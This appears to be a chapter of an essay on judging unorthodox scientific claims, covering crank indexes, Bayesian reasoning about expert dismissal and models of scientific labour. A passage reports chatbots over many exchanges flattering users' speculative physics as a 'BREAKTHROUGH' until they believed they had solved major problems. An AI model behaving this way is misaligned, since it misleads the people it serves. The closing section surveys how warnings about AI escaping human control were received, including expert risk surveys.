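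The first two signs are meant to identify observers who see what they expect to see. Blondlot, for instance, thought a brick could store N-rays, but ten bricks had no more effect than one. He also claimed to locate a beam to within a tenth of a millimetre after it had passed through slits two millimetres wide, which is more accuracy than the apparatus could provide. The last sign doesn't help in judging a new claim, because nobody can see it until the dispute is nearly over.

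*The Crackpot Index* (Baez, 1993) turned signs like Gardner's into a score for new theories of physics. The version dated 1998 gives an author 5 points for each word in capital letters and 5 for each "Einstien". Authors get 10 points for saying they are not good at maths and need someone to supply the equations, 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo, and 50 for offering no concrete testable predictions. The index is partly a joke, and nobody should take the totals literally, because ten words in capitals count as much as offering no testable predictions.

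In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unscientific testimony away from juries, and some of them asked the physicist Robert Park how to recognise it. In *The Seven Warning Signs of Bogus Science*, Park (2003) told them to be suspicious of discoverers who go straight to the media, complain that a powerful establishment is suppressing them, or work in isolation. His other warning signs were effects at the limit of detection, evidence from anecdotes, appeals to a belief's age, and explanations that need new laws of nature. He warned that even a claim with several of these signs could be legitimate.

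### A telephone call from the patent office

The physicist Jeremy Bernstein tested his own signs of a crank on the hardest case he could think of, Albert Einstein. In an essay from the winter of 1977–78, which *In the spirit of science and crankery* (2005) abridges, he imagined that he was a professor of physics in Bern in 1905 and that an unknown patent examiner telephoned him about a paper on moving bodies. Einstein had no university post, and his paper contradicted what physicists believed about space and time. Bernstein asked how the professor could have known that Einstein was not a crank.

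One clue was that the theory agreed with Newton's mechanics wherever physicists had already shown that Newton's mechanics works. In relativity a moving clock runs slow by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 300 metres per second, the speed of a fast airliner, this factor differs from 1 by about 5 parts in 10 trillion. At nine tenths of the speed of light it is about 2.3. The formula therefore explains why nobody had noticed the effect and tells experimenters where to look for it. Crank theories, Bernstein wrote, "usually start and end in midair".

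The other clue was that Einstein's paper was full of predictions. Bernstein had never seen a crank physics theory make a new numerical prediction that anyone could check. Einstein gave formulas for the motion of fast electrons, which the German physicist Walter Kaufmann was already measuring. Kaufmann's 1906 results seemed to contradict the theory, and only later experiments supported it. The professor could therefore have used Bernstein's clues to judge that the paper deserved a test, but not to predict whether it would pass.

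### Ten cases and six signs

The items on these lists concern the person, the evidence or the theory. Most of Gardner's and many of Baez's are about the person, Langmuir's are mainly about the evidence, and both of Bernstein's are about the theory. The table applies two items of each sort to nine cases from earlier sections and to a typical circle-squarer from the Paris archive. "Yes" means the warning sign was present during the main dispute, and a dash means the claim did not rest on measuring an effect.

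| Claimant | Isolated | Alleges persecution or bad motives | Effect near limit of detection | Effect does not grow in better tests | Conflicts with well-tested results | No testable predictions | Accepted now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Wegener | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes, except the mechanism |
| Bretz | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
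| Marshall | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alvarez | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weber | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Blondlot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Fleischmann and Pons | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Velikovsky | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Partly | No |
| Circle-squarer | Yes | No | – | – | Yes | No | No |

Several of these scores are debatable. Wegener was a meteorologist writing about geology, but he argued with geologists for years and some of them supported him. Fleischmann and Pons were respected chemists working outside their field. Bauer defends them in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct* but concedes that they tried to measure radiation without properly learning how.

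Park says Fleischmann and Pons complained that physicists were protecting their own fusion research. Marshall's "Acid Mafia" jibe is similar, so both cases get a "yes". Semmelweis gets a "partly" because he attacked his critics in print only after most of them had made up their minds. Velikovsky gets a "yes" even though his complaint was partly true. The typical circle-squarer gets a "no" because few authors in the archive behaved unreasonably.

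On the limit-of-detection criterion, Wegener gets a "partly" because his Greenland measurements failed but his rocks and fossils were easy to see. The Alvarez group gets a "no" because its iridium, though scarce, was far above the background level. Fleischmann and Pons get a "partly" because their heat was large enough to measure but depended on the correction for escaping gas.

The column on well-tested results is the hardest to fill in fairly. Wegener and Bretz broke no law of physics, but critics showed that the causes they first proposed were too weak. Weber's waves agreed with general relativity, although the energy they seemed to need was hard to explain. Blondlot gets a "partly" because, as Langmuir recounts, he excused his impossible accuracy by saying that N-rays did not follow the ordinary laws of science. Semmelweis contradicted what most doctors believed about bad air. They had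 never tested that belief as physicists had tested mechanics, but a doctor in 1850 might well have given him a "yes".

### Which signs separate the accepted from the rejected

The two items about the person are poor at identifying who was wrong. Weber and Blondlot get a "no" on both and were wrong, while Marshall gets a "yes" on one and was right. Bauer describes another case that these items would miss. In the 1960s, chemists in the Soviet Union reported a dense form of water that did not freeze or boil normally. Laboratories around the world produced this "polywater", and a leading British physicist called it the most important discovery of its kind that century, but it turned out to be contaminated water.

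Checking whether the effect failed to grow in better tests correctly sorts all eight claims that rested on a measured effect. This is limited support for the criterion, because scientists rejected claims for much the same reason. The criterion also can't help anyone decide whether to begin testing. But a reader can check one part of it as soon as a claim appears, by asking whether a stronger cause produced a bigger effect. If the researcher has never tried this, it is the obvious next experiment.

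Checking for conflict with well-tested results identifies Velikovsky and the circle-squarer, who measured nothing. A reader can do this without a laboratory, but has to know which results the field has really tested. The item on testable predictions hardly separates cranks from scientists in these cases, since even a circle-squarer offers a value of π that an examiner can check with arithmetic. It may work better on the claims scientists receive in their everyday mail, because untestable claims rarely become famous cases.

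This table can't provide reliable error rates, because the cases are famous, the scorers knew how each one ended, and choosing six items from more than forty leaves plenty of room to find a pattern. Even a fair sample of this size would prove little, since a sign absent from five randomly chosen true claims could still be present in as many as 45 per cent of all true claims (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### Bauer's objection

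Bauer, a chemist who turned to the study of science, argues that Langmuir's signs fit a great deal of good research. Particle physicists look for effects that appear only after computers have removed the background noise. Physicists claim that atomic clocks are accurate to ten or more decimal places, and cosmologists propose universes with 11 dimensions. Lakatos showed that scientists regularly adjust minor assumptions to protect a theory, which looks much like making excuses. Bauer adds that Blondlot and the others worked the same way when they were wrong as when they won praise. Blondlot had measured the speed of X-rays by judging the brightness of sparks before he used sparks to look for N-rays.

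Some of these comparisons leave out what the signs are meant to detect. A real particle's signal grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the random noise grows only as the square root, so four times as much data makes the signal stand out twice as clearly. A physicist can also check one atomic clock against another. Neither was true of N-rays. Bauer is more convincing about excuses and strange theories, since a critic often can't tell at the time whether an excuse, such as gas in the tube, is true.

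His objection is decisive against using a list to prove that a claim is false, but it matters less if the list only helps people choose what to read. *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, a reprint of Baez's index, explains that he learned the signs by moderating a physics newsgroup, a role he eventually quit. In *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell adapted the index for a mailing list on prime numbers. His version gives an author credit for each refereed paper in a closely related area, and he advises members that it is usually best not to answer crackpots. If a moderator ranks a good message too low, the mistake is small and the author can appeal.

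Park was writing for judges, who may decide a case by excluding an expert, so a court needs a more reliable list than someone sorting messages does. Scientists have also treated Langmuir's signs as conclusive. According to Bauer, the 1985 edition of Langmuir's talk added the detection of gravitational waves to its examples of pathological science. That label fit Weber's pulses but not the search for gravitational waves, which succeeded thirty years later.

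### What language models have changed

Gardner could rely on most cranks knowing too little to write anything with "even a surface resemblance to a significant study", though there were always exceptions. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) notes that the alternative papers on the viXra archive usually come from qualified scientists who can write in the standard style. Since 2025 almost anyone has been able to do so with a chatbot, which corrects the spelling, removes the capitals and supplies equations for an author who can't do the maths.

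A chatbot may also supply the grandiosity. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which users brought chatbots speculative ideas about physics and mathematics. Over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, the chatbot told them that their work was a "BREAKTHROUGH" or "PhD-LEVEL", and it rarely suggested that they consult a professional. Users who had begun with doubts ended up certain that they had solved quantum gravity or the Riemann hypothesis. This certainty came partly from the conversation, and a fairly ordinary person could acquire it in an afternoon, whereas Gardner took such certainty as a sign of the author's character.

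Scientists now hear from many people who believe they have made a breakthrough with AI's help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* warns that far more people have been fooled into believing this than have made a discovery. In October 2026, a physics blogger who had written about using AI on a publishable problem had to address readers who wanted to show him something even more impressive. His general answer is the title of his post *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* (4gravitons, 2026).

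However, the use of AI is not itself a good warning sign. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished research problems that take leading theorists about a day each. An outsider with such a model has a better chance than before of producing something correct, so a reader who rejects everything made with AI will miss more correct work than a reader in 1952 missed by rejecting everything written in capitals.

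A long list of relevant references has also become a less reliable sign that an author knows the field. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that papers written with AI cite a wider range of work, but that the researchers who found this could not tell whether the citations were appropriate. It also cites a study in which specialised legal research tools gave false information, or misstated what a source supports, 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Il Post's *Il lavoro di chi rivede gli articoli scientifici si è molto complicato* (2026) reports that, as a result, journal reviewers need more time to find the errors in weak papers that look plausible.

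There are also more papers to check. *HEP-TH and AI* finds that submissions to arXiv's high-energy theory section were about a third higher in 2026 than in earlier years, and 49 per cent higher in August than a year before.

Bernstein's two clues hold up best among the signs a reader can check without a laboratory. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) sets almost the same requirements for any machine-made theory, which must agree with known physics and make testable predictions. A reader can ask the author to derive one well-known result from the new theory and to name one quantity for which it gives a different number from the accepted theory. Many authors will have no answer, since most of these theories are guesses without numbers, according to a comment on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. A chatbot can produce a derivation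 on request, so the reader still has to check it line by line, which takes far longer than spotting surface signs such as a misspelled name.

The items about evidence are harder to fake, because even if a language model invents a table of measurements, it can't make the effect appear in another laboratory or grow when measured with a better detector.

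## What dismissal says about truth, and how much attention a claim deserves

A reader with no time to check a new theory can also go by what specialists think of it. People often hear about an unorthodox claim and its dismissal by experts at the same time, and they have to decide how much the dismissal should count. The claim's defenders tend to reply that experts dismissed Galileo too.

### The Galileo gambit

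Critics call this reply the Galileo gambit. Its strong form is that rejection by the establishment is a sign that a claim is right, while its weak form is only that such rejection is no evidence against a claim, because the establishment has often been wrong.

Galileo is a poor example of scientists rejecting a colleague who was right. The surgeon and blogger Orac points out in *The Galileo Gambit* that the Church, not his fellow scientists, persecuted Galileo. Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed most of his telescopic discoveries in 1611, 22 years before the Inquisition convicted him. His favourite argument for a moving Earth was also wrong, because it implied one high tide a day and most ports have two. Ball defends even the cardinals who supposedly refused to look through the telescope, because it was a new instrument that took practice to use and they couldn't be sure it didn't create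 illusions. Some people prefer the name "Semmelweis gambit", which fits better because other doctors did reject Semmelweis.

People who use the gambit often add a list of experts' failed predictions, such as Lord Kelvin's supposed remark that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Some of these quotations may be legends, and others were reasonable when they were made. One list includes a British surgeon who said in 1873 that the abdomen, chest and brain would be closed to surgery forever. Orac notes that some abdominal operations at the time killed nearly half the patients.

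### What Bayes' rule says about rejection

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unorthodox claims is true, and that specialists dismiss half of the true claims and 99 per cent of the false ones. Out of a million claims, 1,000 are true and 999,000 are false. The specialists dismiss 500 of the true ones and 989,010 of the false ones, so the chance that a dismissed claim is true is

500 ÷ (500 + 989,010) ≈ 1 in 2,000

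These specialists are poor at recognising the truth, since they dismiss half of the true claims, but their dismissal still halves the chance that a claim is true. The strong form of the gambit confuses the share of true claims that were dismissed, which is half, with the share of dismissed claims that are true, which is one in 2,000. A history of great discoveries can illustrate the first share but gives no information about the second.

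Dismissal would count in a claim's favour only if specialists dismissed true claims at a higher rate than false ones. In this example, the rate would have to be about 1,000 times higher for a dismissed claim to be more likely true than false.

The weak form fails for a similar reason. The Bayes factor for a dismissal is

chance of dismissal if the claim is true ÷ chance of dismissal if it is false

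In the example this factor is 0.50 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.51. Rejection is no evidence only if the factor is exactly 1, which means that specialists can't tell true claims from false ones at all. Their interest is much better evidence in the example than their dismissal. They dismiss all but 10,490 of the million claims, and 500 of the remaining claims, or about 1 in 21, are true.

In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked researchers where they had submitted each of 10,580 ecology papers before it was published. Editors were 23 per cent as likely to reject a future highly cited paper without review as a run-of-the-mill one, and 41 per cent as likely to reject it after review. As Bayes factors, 0.23 and 0.41 are stronger evidence than the 0.51 in the example.

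The ecology survey got replies from only about a quarter of the authors, left out papers that were never published, and relied on citations, which measure influence rather than truth. Papers in famous journals also attract citations because of where they appear. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes an economics study that avoids this last problem by following papers a journal rejected. Those that reviewers had scored higher later collected more citations, even though the journal had published none of them.

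### When dismissal carries little information

How much an outsider can learn from a dismissal depends on what the critics did. The table compares three invented groups of critics that each consider a claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true.

| What the critics do | Dismiss if true | Dismiss if false | Bayes factor | Chance that a dismissed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything of its kind unread | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
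| Look at it briefly | 50% | 99% | 0.51 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Run a good test | 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 1 in 9,900 |

The first group's refusal gives an outsider no new information, because they would have refused whether or not the claim was true. For example, the Paris Academy's refusal to read a paper on squaring the circle in 1776 was no evidence about that paper. To judge it, an outsider had to look at the Academy's reasons, which were good. The Greek officials who turned down Lykoudis's trial also had no results, so their refusal was weak evidence about his pill. Rejection by the scientists who announced that no evidence could convince them of telepathy was weak evidence too. But a factor of 1 leaves a claim's probability unchanged, and claimants who complain that nobody has read their work sometimes write as if being ignored raised it.

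Many journal rejections fall between the first two rows. The University of Vermont reports that editors at *Science* reject about 80 per cent of submissions before peer review. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a single editor usually makes these decisions quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a quick look at the paper. When several editors at one journal independently screened the same papers, they agreed only modestly.

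Dismissals are also stronger evidence against a claim when they are independent. If ten specialists each looked briefly and reached their own conclusions, and each dismissal multiplied the odds on the claim by 0.51, the odds would fall more than 900-fold. If nine of them repeated the first, the odds would only halve. The physicists in different countries who failed to see N-rays were close to the first case. Even a unanimous field is closer to the second if it has stopped reading about the subject.

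### Why nobody knows the base rate

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 was invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a base rate of 1 in 20, a dismissed claim would have about 1 chance in 39 of being true. With 1 in 10,000, it would have about 1 in 20,000. Nobody has counted the unknowns whose ideas never succeed, but the science writer Michael Shermer, whom Orac quotes, guessed that there are "a thousand (or ten thousand)" of them for every Galileo.

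The historical record can't show what share of dismissed claims were true, because people remember the ones that succeeded and forget most of the ones that failed. This makes dismissed claims look better than they were. The record can also mislead in the other direction, because a true claim that nobody rediscovers looks the same as a false one. Lykoudis would probably be forgotten or remembered as a quack if Marshall had not shown that an infection causes ulcers.

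Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, searched autobiographies, Nobel lectures and similar accounts. He found 19 scientists whose colleagues had resisted the discovery that later won them a Nobel Prize, and 24 whose papers on such a discovery had met resistance from editors or referees. Those are fewer than one in ten of the more than 500 people who had won a science Nobel by then. The true share could be much higher, because many winners may have met resistance without writing about it.

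The cases also differ widely. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's report of the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells get energy, because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. By contrast, all three of Thomas Cech's referees objected to his description of RNA as acting like an enzyme, a role biologists thought only proteins could play. In 1980 reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health turned down Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He did it anyway, and when he applied again four years later, their reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

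Campanario warns that his sample isn't systematic and can't be generalised even to other Nobel winners. Because he started from discoveries that succeeded, he could learn something about how often specialists resist true claims. The gambit depends on how often resisted claims turn out to be true, which his sample can't show.

Counting failures as well as successes requires a list of every submission. Siler, Lee and Bero had such a list for three leading medical journals in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2014). According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 manuscripts and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The accepted papers were cited more often on average, but the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

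Chance could easily have produced the last result. Of the 819 papers that were eventually published, 757 (92.4 per cent) had been rejected. If editors had chosen at random, the probability that the top 14 would all have been rejected is about one in three (0.924¹⁴ ≈ 0.33). The editors were better than chance at judging ordinary papers, but there is no sign that they could spot the exceptional ones. These were mostly conventional medical papers, so the results don't give a base rate for fringe claims.

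The historian Frank Sulloway collected scientists' reactions to major innovations for his 1996 book *Born to Rebel*, mainly to see whether birth order predicts who accepts new ideas. He needed debates that left a record of many people's opinions, so he could not include ideas that everyone ignored.

The Paris Academy's archive comes closest to a full count for one kind of fringe claim. It holds more than 300 papers on squaring the circle, and none succeeded. If nobody had known the problem was impossible, 300 failures would still have been consistent with a success rate of up to about 1 per cent. The count is also of little use for judging other kinds of claim. A proposal from a pathologist with a microscope slide belongs in a different reference class from a valet's value of π, and much of the argument about a new claim is about which class it belongs in.

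### When a look is worth its cost

A claim's chance of being true doesn't settle how much attention it deserves. Someone deciding whether to examine it also needs to know what the examination would cost and what it could achieve. Let

- p be the chance that the claim is true,
- d be the chance that the examination would show this if it is true,
- V be the value of finding out, compared with carrying on in ignorance,
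- c be the cost of the examination.

The examination pays off only if the claim is true and the examination detects it, which happens with probability p × d. Its expected benefit is therefore p × d × V, and it is worth doing when

p × d × V > c

This version leaves out the value of disproving a false claim, which can matter when many people believe it or are spending money on it. It also assumes that the examiner has no better use for the time. If there isn't enough time to examine every claim that passes, it makes sense to rank them by expected benefit per dollar, or (p × d × V) ÷ c.

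Suppose that someone proposes a cheap treatment for a common disease. Specialists have dismissed it, which leaves it 1 chance in 2,000 of working. If it does work, finding out would be worth $10 million. A clinical trial would cost $20,000 and would have a 90 per cent chance of revealing a real effect. The expected benefit is

1/2,000 × 0.9 × $10 million = $4,500

This is less than the trial costs, so nobody should go straight to a trial. But suppose a specialist could first spend a day checking the proposer's records, for $500, and that 80 per cent of true claims would pass but only 5 per cent of false ones. A claim that passed would have about 1 chance in 126 of being true. The trial's expected benefit would then be about $71,000, far more than its cost.

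The whole plan is also worthwhile from the start. About 5 per cent of such claims would reach the trial, so the average cost per claim is $500 plus about $1,000. The expected benefit is

1/2,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $10 million = $3,600

A funder who treated 2,000 such claims this way would spend about $3 million and find, on average, fewer than one treatment that works. Although almost every check would look like wasted effort, the policy would still be good. But if a working treatment were worth only $4 million, the policy would lose money.

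The rule helps explain some earlier judgements. Lykoudis's trial was cheap and had a high d, so it was worth running even if p was low. Wegener's attempt to measure Greenland's movement had a very low d. Cold fusion was unlikely, but its V was large enough to justify some expensive tests.

The value term is also the easiest to abuse. A claimant can appear to earn ten times the attention just by promising ten times as much. One safeguard is to lower p as the promise grows, because many more people can make a grand promise than can keep one. Another is to insist on a cheap first test that the claim could fail. In the example, the plan is good only because it includes the $500 check.

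### Kitcher's division of labour

So far the rule has covered a single examiner deciding alone. A scientific community also has to divide its members among rival theories, and the best division may require some people to work on a theory that all of them think is probably false. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) illustrates this with chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If every chemist uses X-rays, nobody builds models, and the whole community fails if X-rays don't work.

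In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, n people working on a method have a chance of success of

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance the method would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new worker adds less than the one before. If N people are available and at most one method can succeed, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

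In an example with 100 chemists and k = 0.1, X-rays have a 60 per cent chance of success and models have a 30 per cent chance. If everyone uses X-rays, the community's chance of success is 60 per cent. Under the formula, about 53 people use X-rays and 47 use models, which raises the community's chance to 89 per cent. The X-ray method loses almost nothing, because 53 people are nearly as likely to succeed with it as 100.

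Kitcher then asks what selfish chemists would do if everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of a prize. A chemist would leave a crowded method for one less likely to succeed but with fewer rivals for the prize, so ambition can help a community spread its effort across methods. With these numbers, about 68 chemists would settle on X-rays and 32 on models, and the community would succeed 89 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the best division.

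Ambition doesn't draw scientists to a fringe theory in this way. Suppose the second method has only a 1 per cent chance. Under the formula, about 30 of the 100 chemists should still work on it, because 70 are enough for X-rays. But the first chemist to switch would have about 1 chance in 1,000 of winning, compared with 1 in 167 for staying, so nobody switches. Kitcher notes this limit. He also considers methods that produce nothing until enough people work on them, and suggests that laboratory directors can help with those, because a director who changes direction takes a whole group along.

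The figure of 30 chemists is a poor guide to policy, however. They raise the community's chance of success only from 60 to 61 per cent, and in the model they have nothing else to do. Kitcher admits that a fixed workforce is unrealistic. If those chemists could work on another molecule, at most a few should stay with the long shot.

Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, have a more general objection. According to the university's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, they found that slightly weakening two of the key assumptions in models like Kitcher's makes the models behave very differently. Kitcher's prize-seekers, for example, know how likely each method is to succeed, but people working on a fringe claim rarely have such information.

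The basic argument for some diversity doesn't depend on exact probabilities. Kitcher's own example is continental drift. He thinks geology benefited because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it in the 1920s and 1930s, even if the calculations against the forces Wegener proposed made doing so look unreasonable for any one of them.

### Can scientists share too much?

A community that starts out divided may not stay that way, because scientists read one another's results. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a computer simulation to study the effect of this. Doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. They know the old one's success rate, but think the new one's is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment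 seems better, then uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

Chance easily misleads these doctors. The new treatment cures 501 of 1,000 patients on average, but the number typically varies by about 16 either way, and nearly half of all batches have fewer than 500 cures. If everyone sees the same few unlucky batches, they may all go back to the old treatment and stop collecting the data that would reveal their mistake. When each doctor hears only from two neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly and someone is more likely to keep testing the new treatment. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections reached the right answer more often but took longer.

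Philosophers have cited this result as a reason to value isolated or stubborn scientists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with different settings and found that isolation helped only in a narrow range of them. With ten doctors, the benefit fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank in larger communities. When 100 doctors all shared their results, they found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, taking about 20 rounds. When each heard from only two neighbours, they always found it, but took about 1,977 rounds.

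Isolation therefore helps mainly when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the theories. Most of the disputes in earlier sections were not like this. Marshall's treatment reduced relapses so much that one modest trial could show the effect, however doctors communicated. Telepathy comes closer to Zollman's conditions, because the claimed effect and most of the studies are small, but the obvious remedy is a larger experiment.

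Ignoring colleagues' evidence can delay agreement on the truth. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports this delay in simulations where people gave less weight to evidence from their neighbours.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ways to keep a community from settling too early on a poor theory. Some researchers can keep testing the less favoured option while sharing everything they find, or a field can require a minimum amount of data before anyone treats a question as closed. They also note that all the models they discussed support one of Zollman's conclusions, that scientists need to disagree for a while before they reach a reliable consensus.

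## How warnings of AI catastrophe have been received

In Zollman's simulations, a community does better if a few members keep testing an option that the others have given up. For about fifty years, hardly anyone tested the claim that machines could escape human control, although well-known scientists had made it.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think they would soon surpass people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so people need to be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

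The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and mostly welcomed it. But as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes, he added the condition that the machine stay controllable.

Wiener got the clearest answer of the three. Arthur Samuel, who had written an early draughts-playing program, replied in *Science* the same year that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. Samuel had examined the argument, but his reply missed part of it, because Wiener also worried about machines that follow a badly chosen instruction exactly. Computer scientists largely ignored the warnings by Turing and Good. Some quoted them, but nobody started a research programme on controlling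 such machines. The computers of the 1960s would have made it hard to know what to study.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, all established researchers, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman. The panel included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent sceptics of AI catastrophe, but none of the writers who were then warning about it.

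*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a panel divided into three groups. One considered the pace of AI and fears of losing control, another took nearer-term problems, and the third took law and ethics. The panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, talked by email and telephone for several months, and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

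The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, and suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. It also recommended research on ways to check how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that others could study how likely one was. The panel therefore rejected the warning after examining it, but left some room for further study.

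The interim report's weakness was that it did not explain the panel's scepticism. It mentioned a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" without setting it out, and the panel had not yet issued its final report. Unlike the 1784 report on mesmerism, whose reasoning readers could check test by test, the interim report gave readers in 2009 only the panel's opinion. The closest it came to an argument was a remark that AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, which was a reason to think the danger was far off but not that it was small.

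In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the AI field and seemed alarmist. He added that a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

### Overpopulation on Mars and a survey of AAAI fellows

The warnings reached a wide audience in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke publicly about the danger. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that the famous people raising the alarm were not AI researchers, and quoted Etzioni as saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". The same year Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

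Ng knew the case he was dismissing, since he had been at Asilomar. He argued that nobody can usefully work on such a distant problem. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already answered this argument. It also described human-level AI as unlikely within twenty years, but argued that making it safe would take several decades of research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later suggested a different comparison, a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

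Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought with a survey, which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the AAAI sent 193 of its fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked them one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who replied (41 per cent), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

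Etzioni presented this as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked the experts whether AI was a threat, but had assumed that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon and so no cause for concern. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni was using that answer as evidence that Russell wasn't worried.

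Etzioni's critics cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the leading researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. The survey was more relevant than predicted dates for the arrival of such AI, but it was weak evidence, because only 29 of the 100 people in that group had answered and "badly" included outcomes far milder than extinction. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not defend using the predicted dates to judge the danger.

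### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the danger directly since 2016, inviting people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. The third column gives respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The last column gives the year by which they thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

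| Survey | Respondents and response rate | Median chance | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 (10%) | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the early medians. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, gives the mean as 18.3 per cent. The mean was well above the median because some people gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

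The main question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. People often shorten this. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the danger, describes the median view as a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is even easier to misread. Its 272 experts gave most of the risks they rated more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion counted as one.

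Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. AI Impacts got an even-chance date of 2042 when it asked when machines could take over every task, and 2098 when it asked about every occupation. Answers about extinction have varied less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 three of four differently worded questions had a median answer of 5 per cent and the fourth had a median of 10 per cent.

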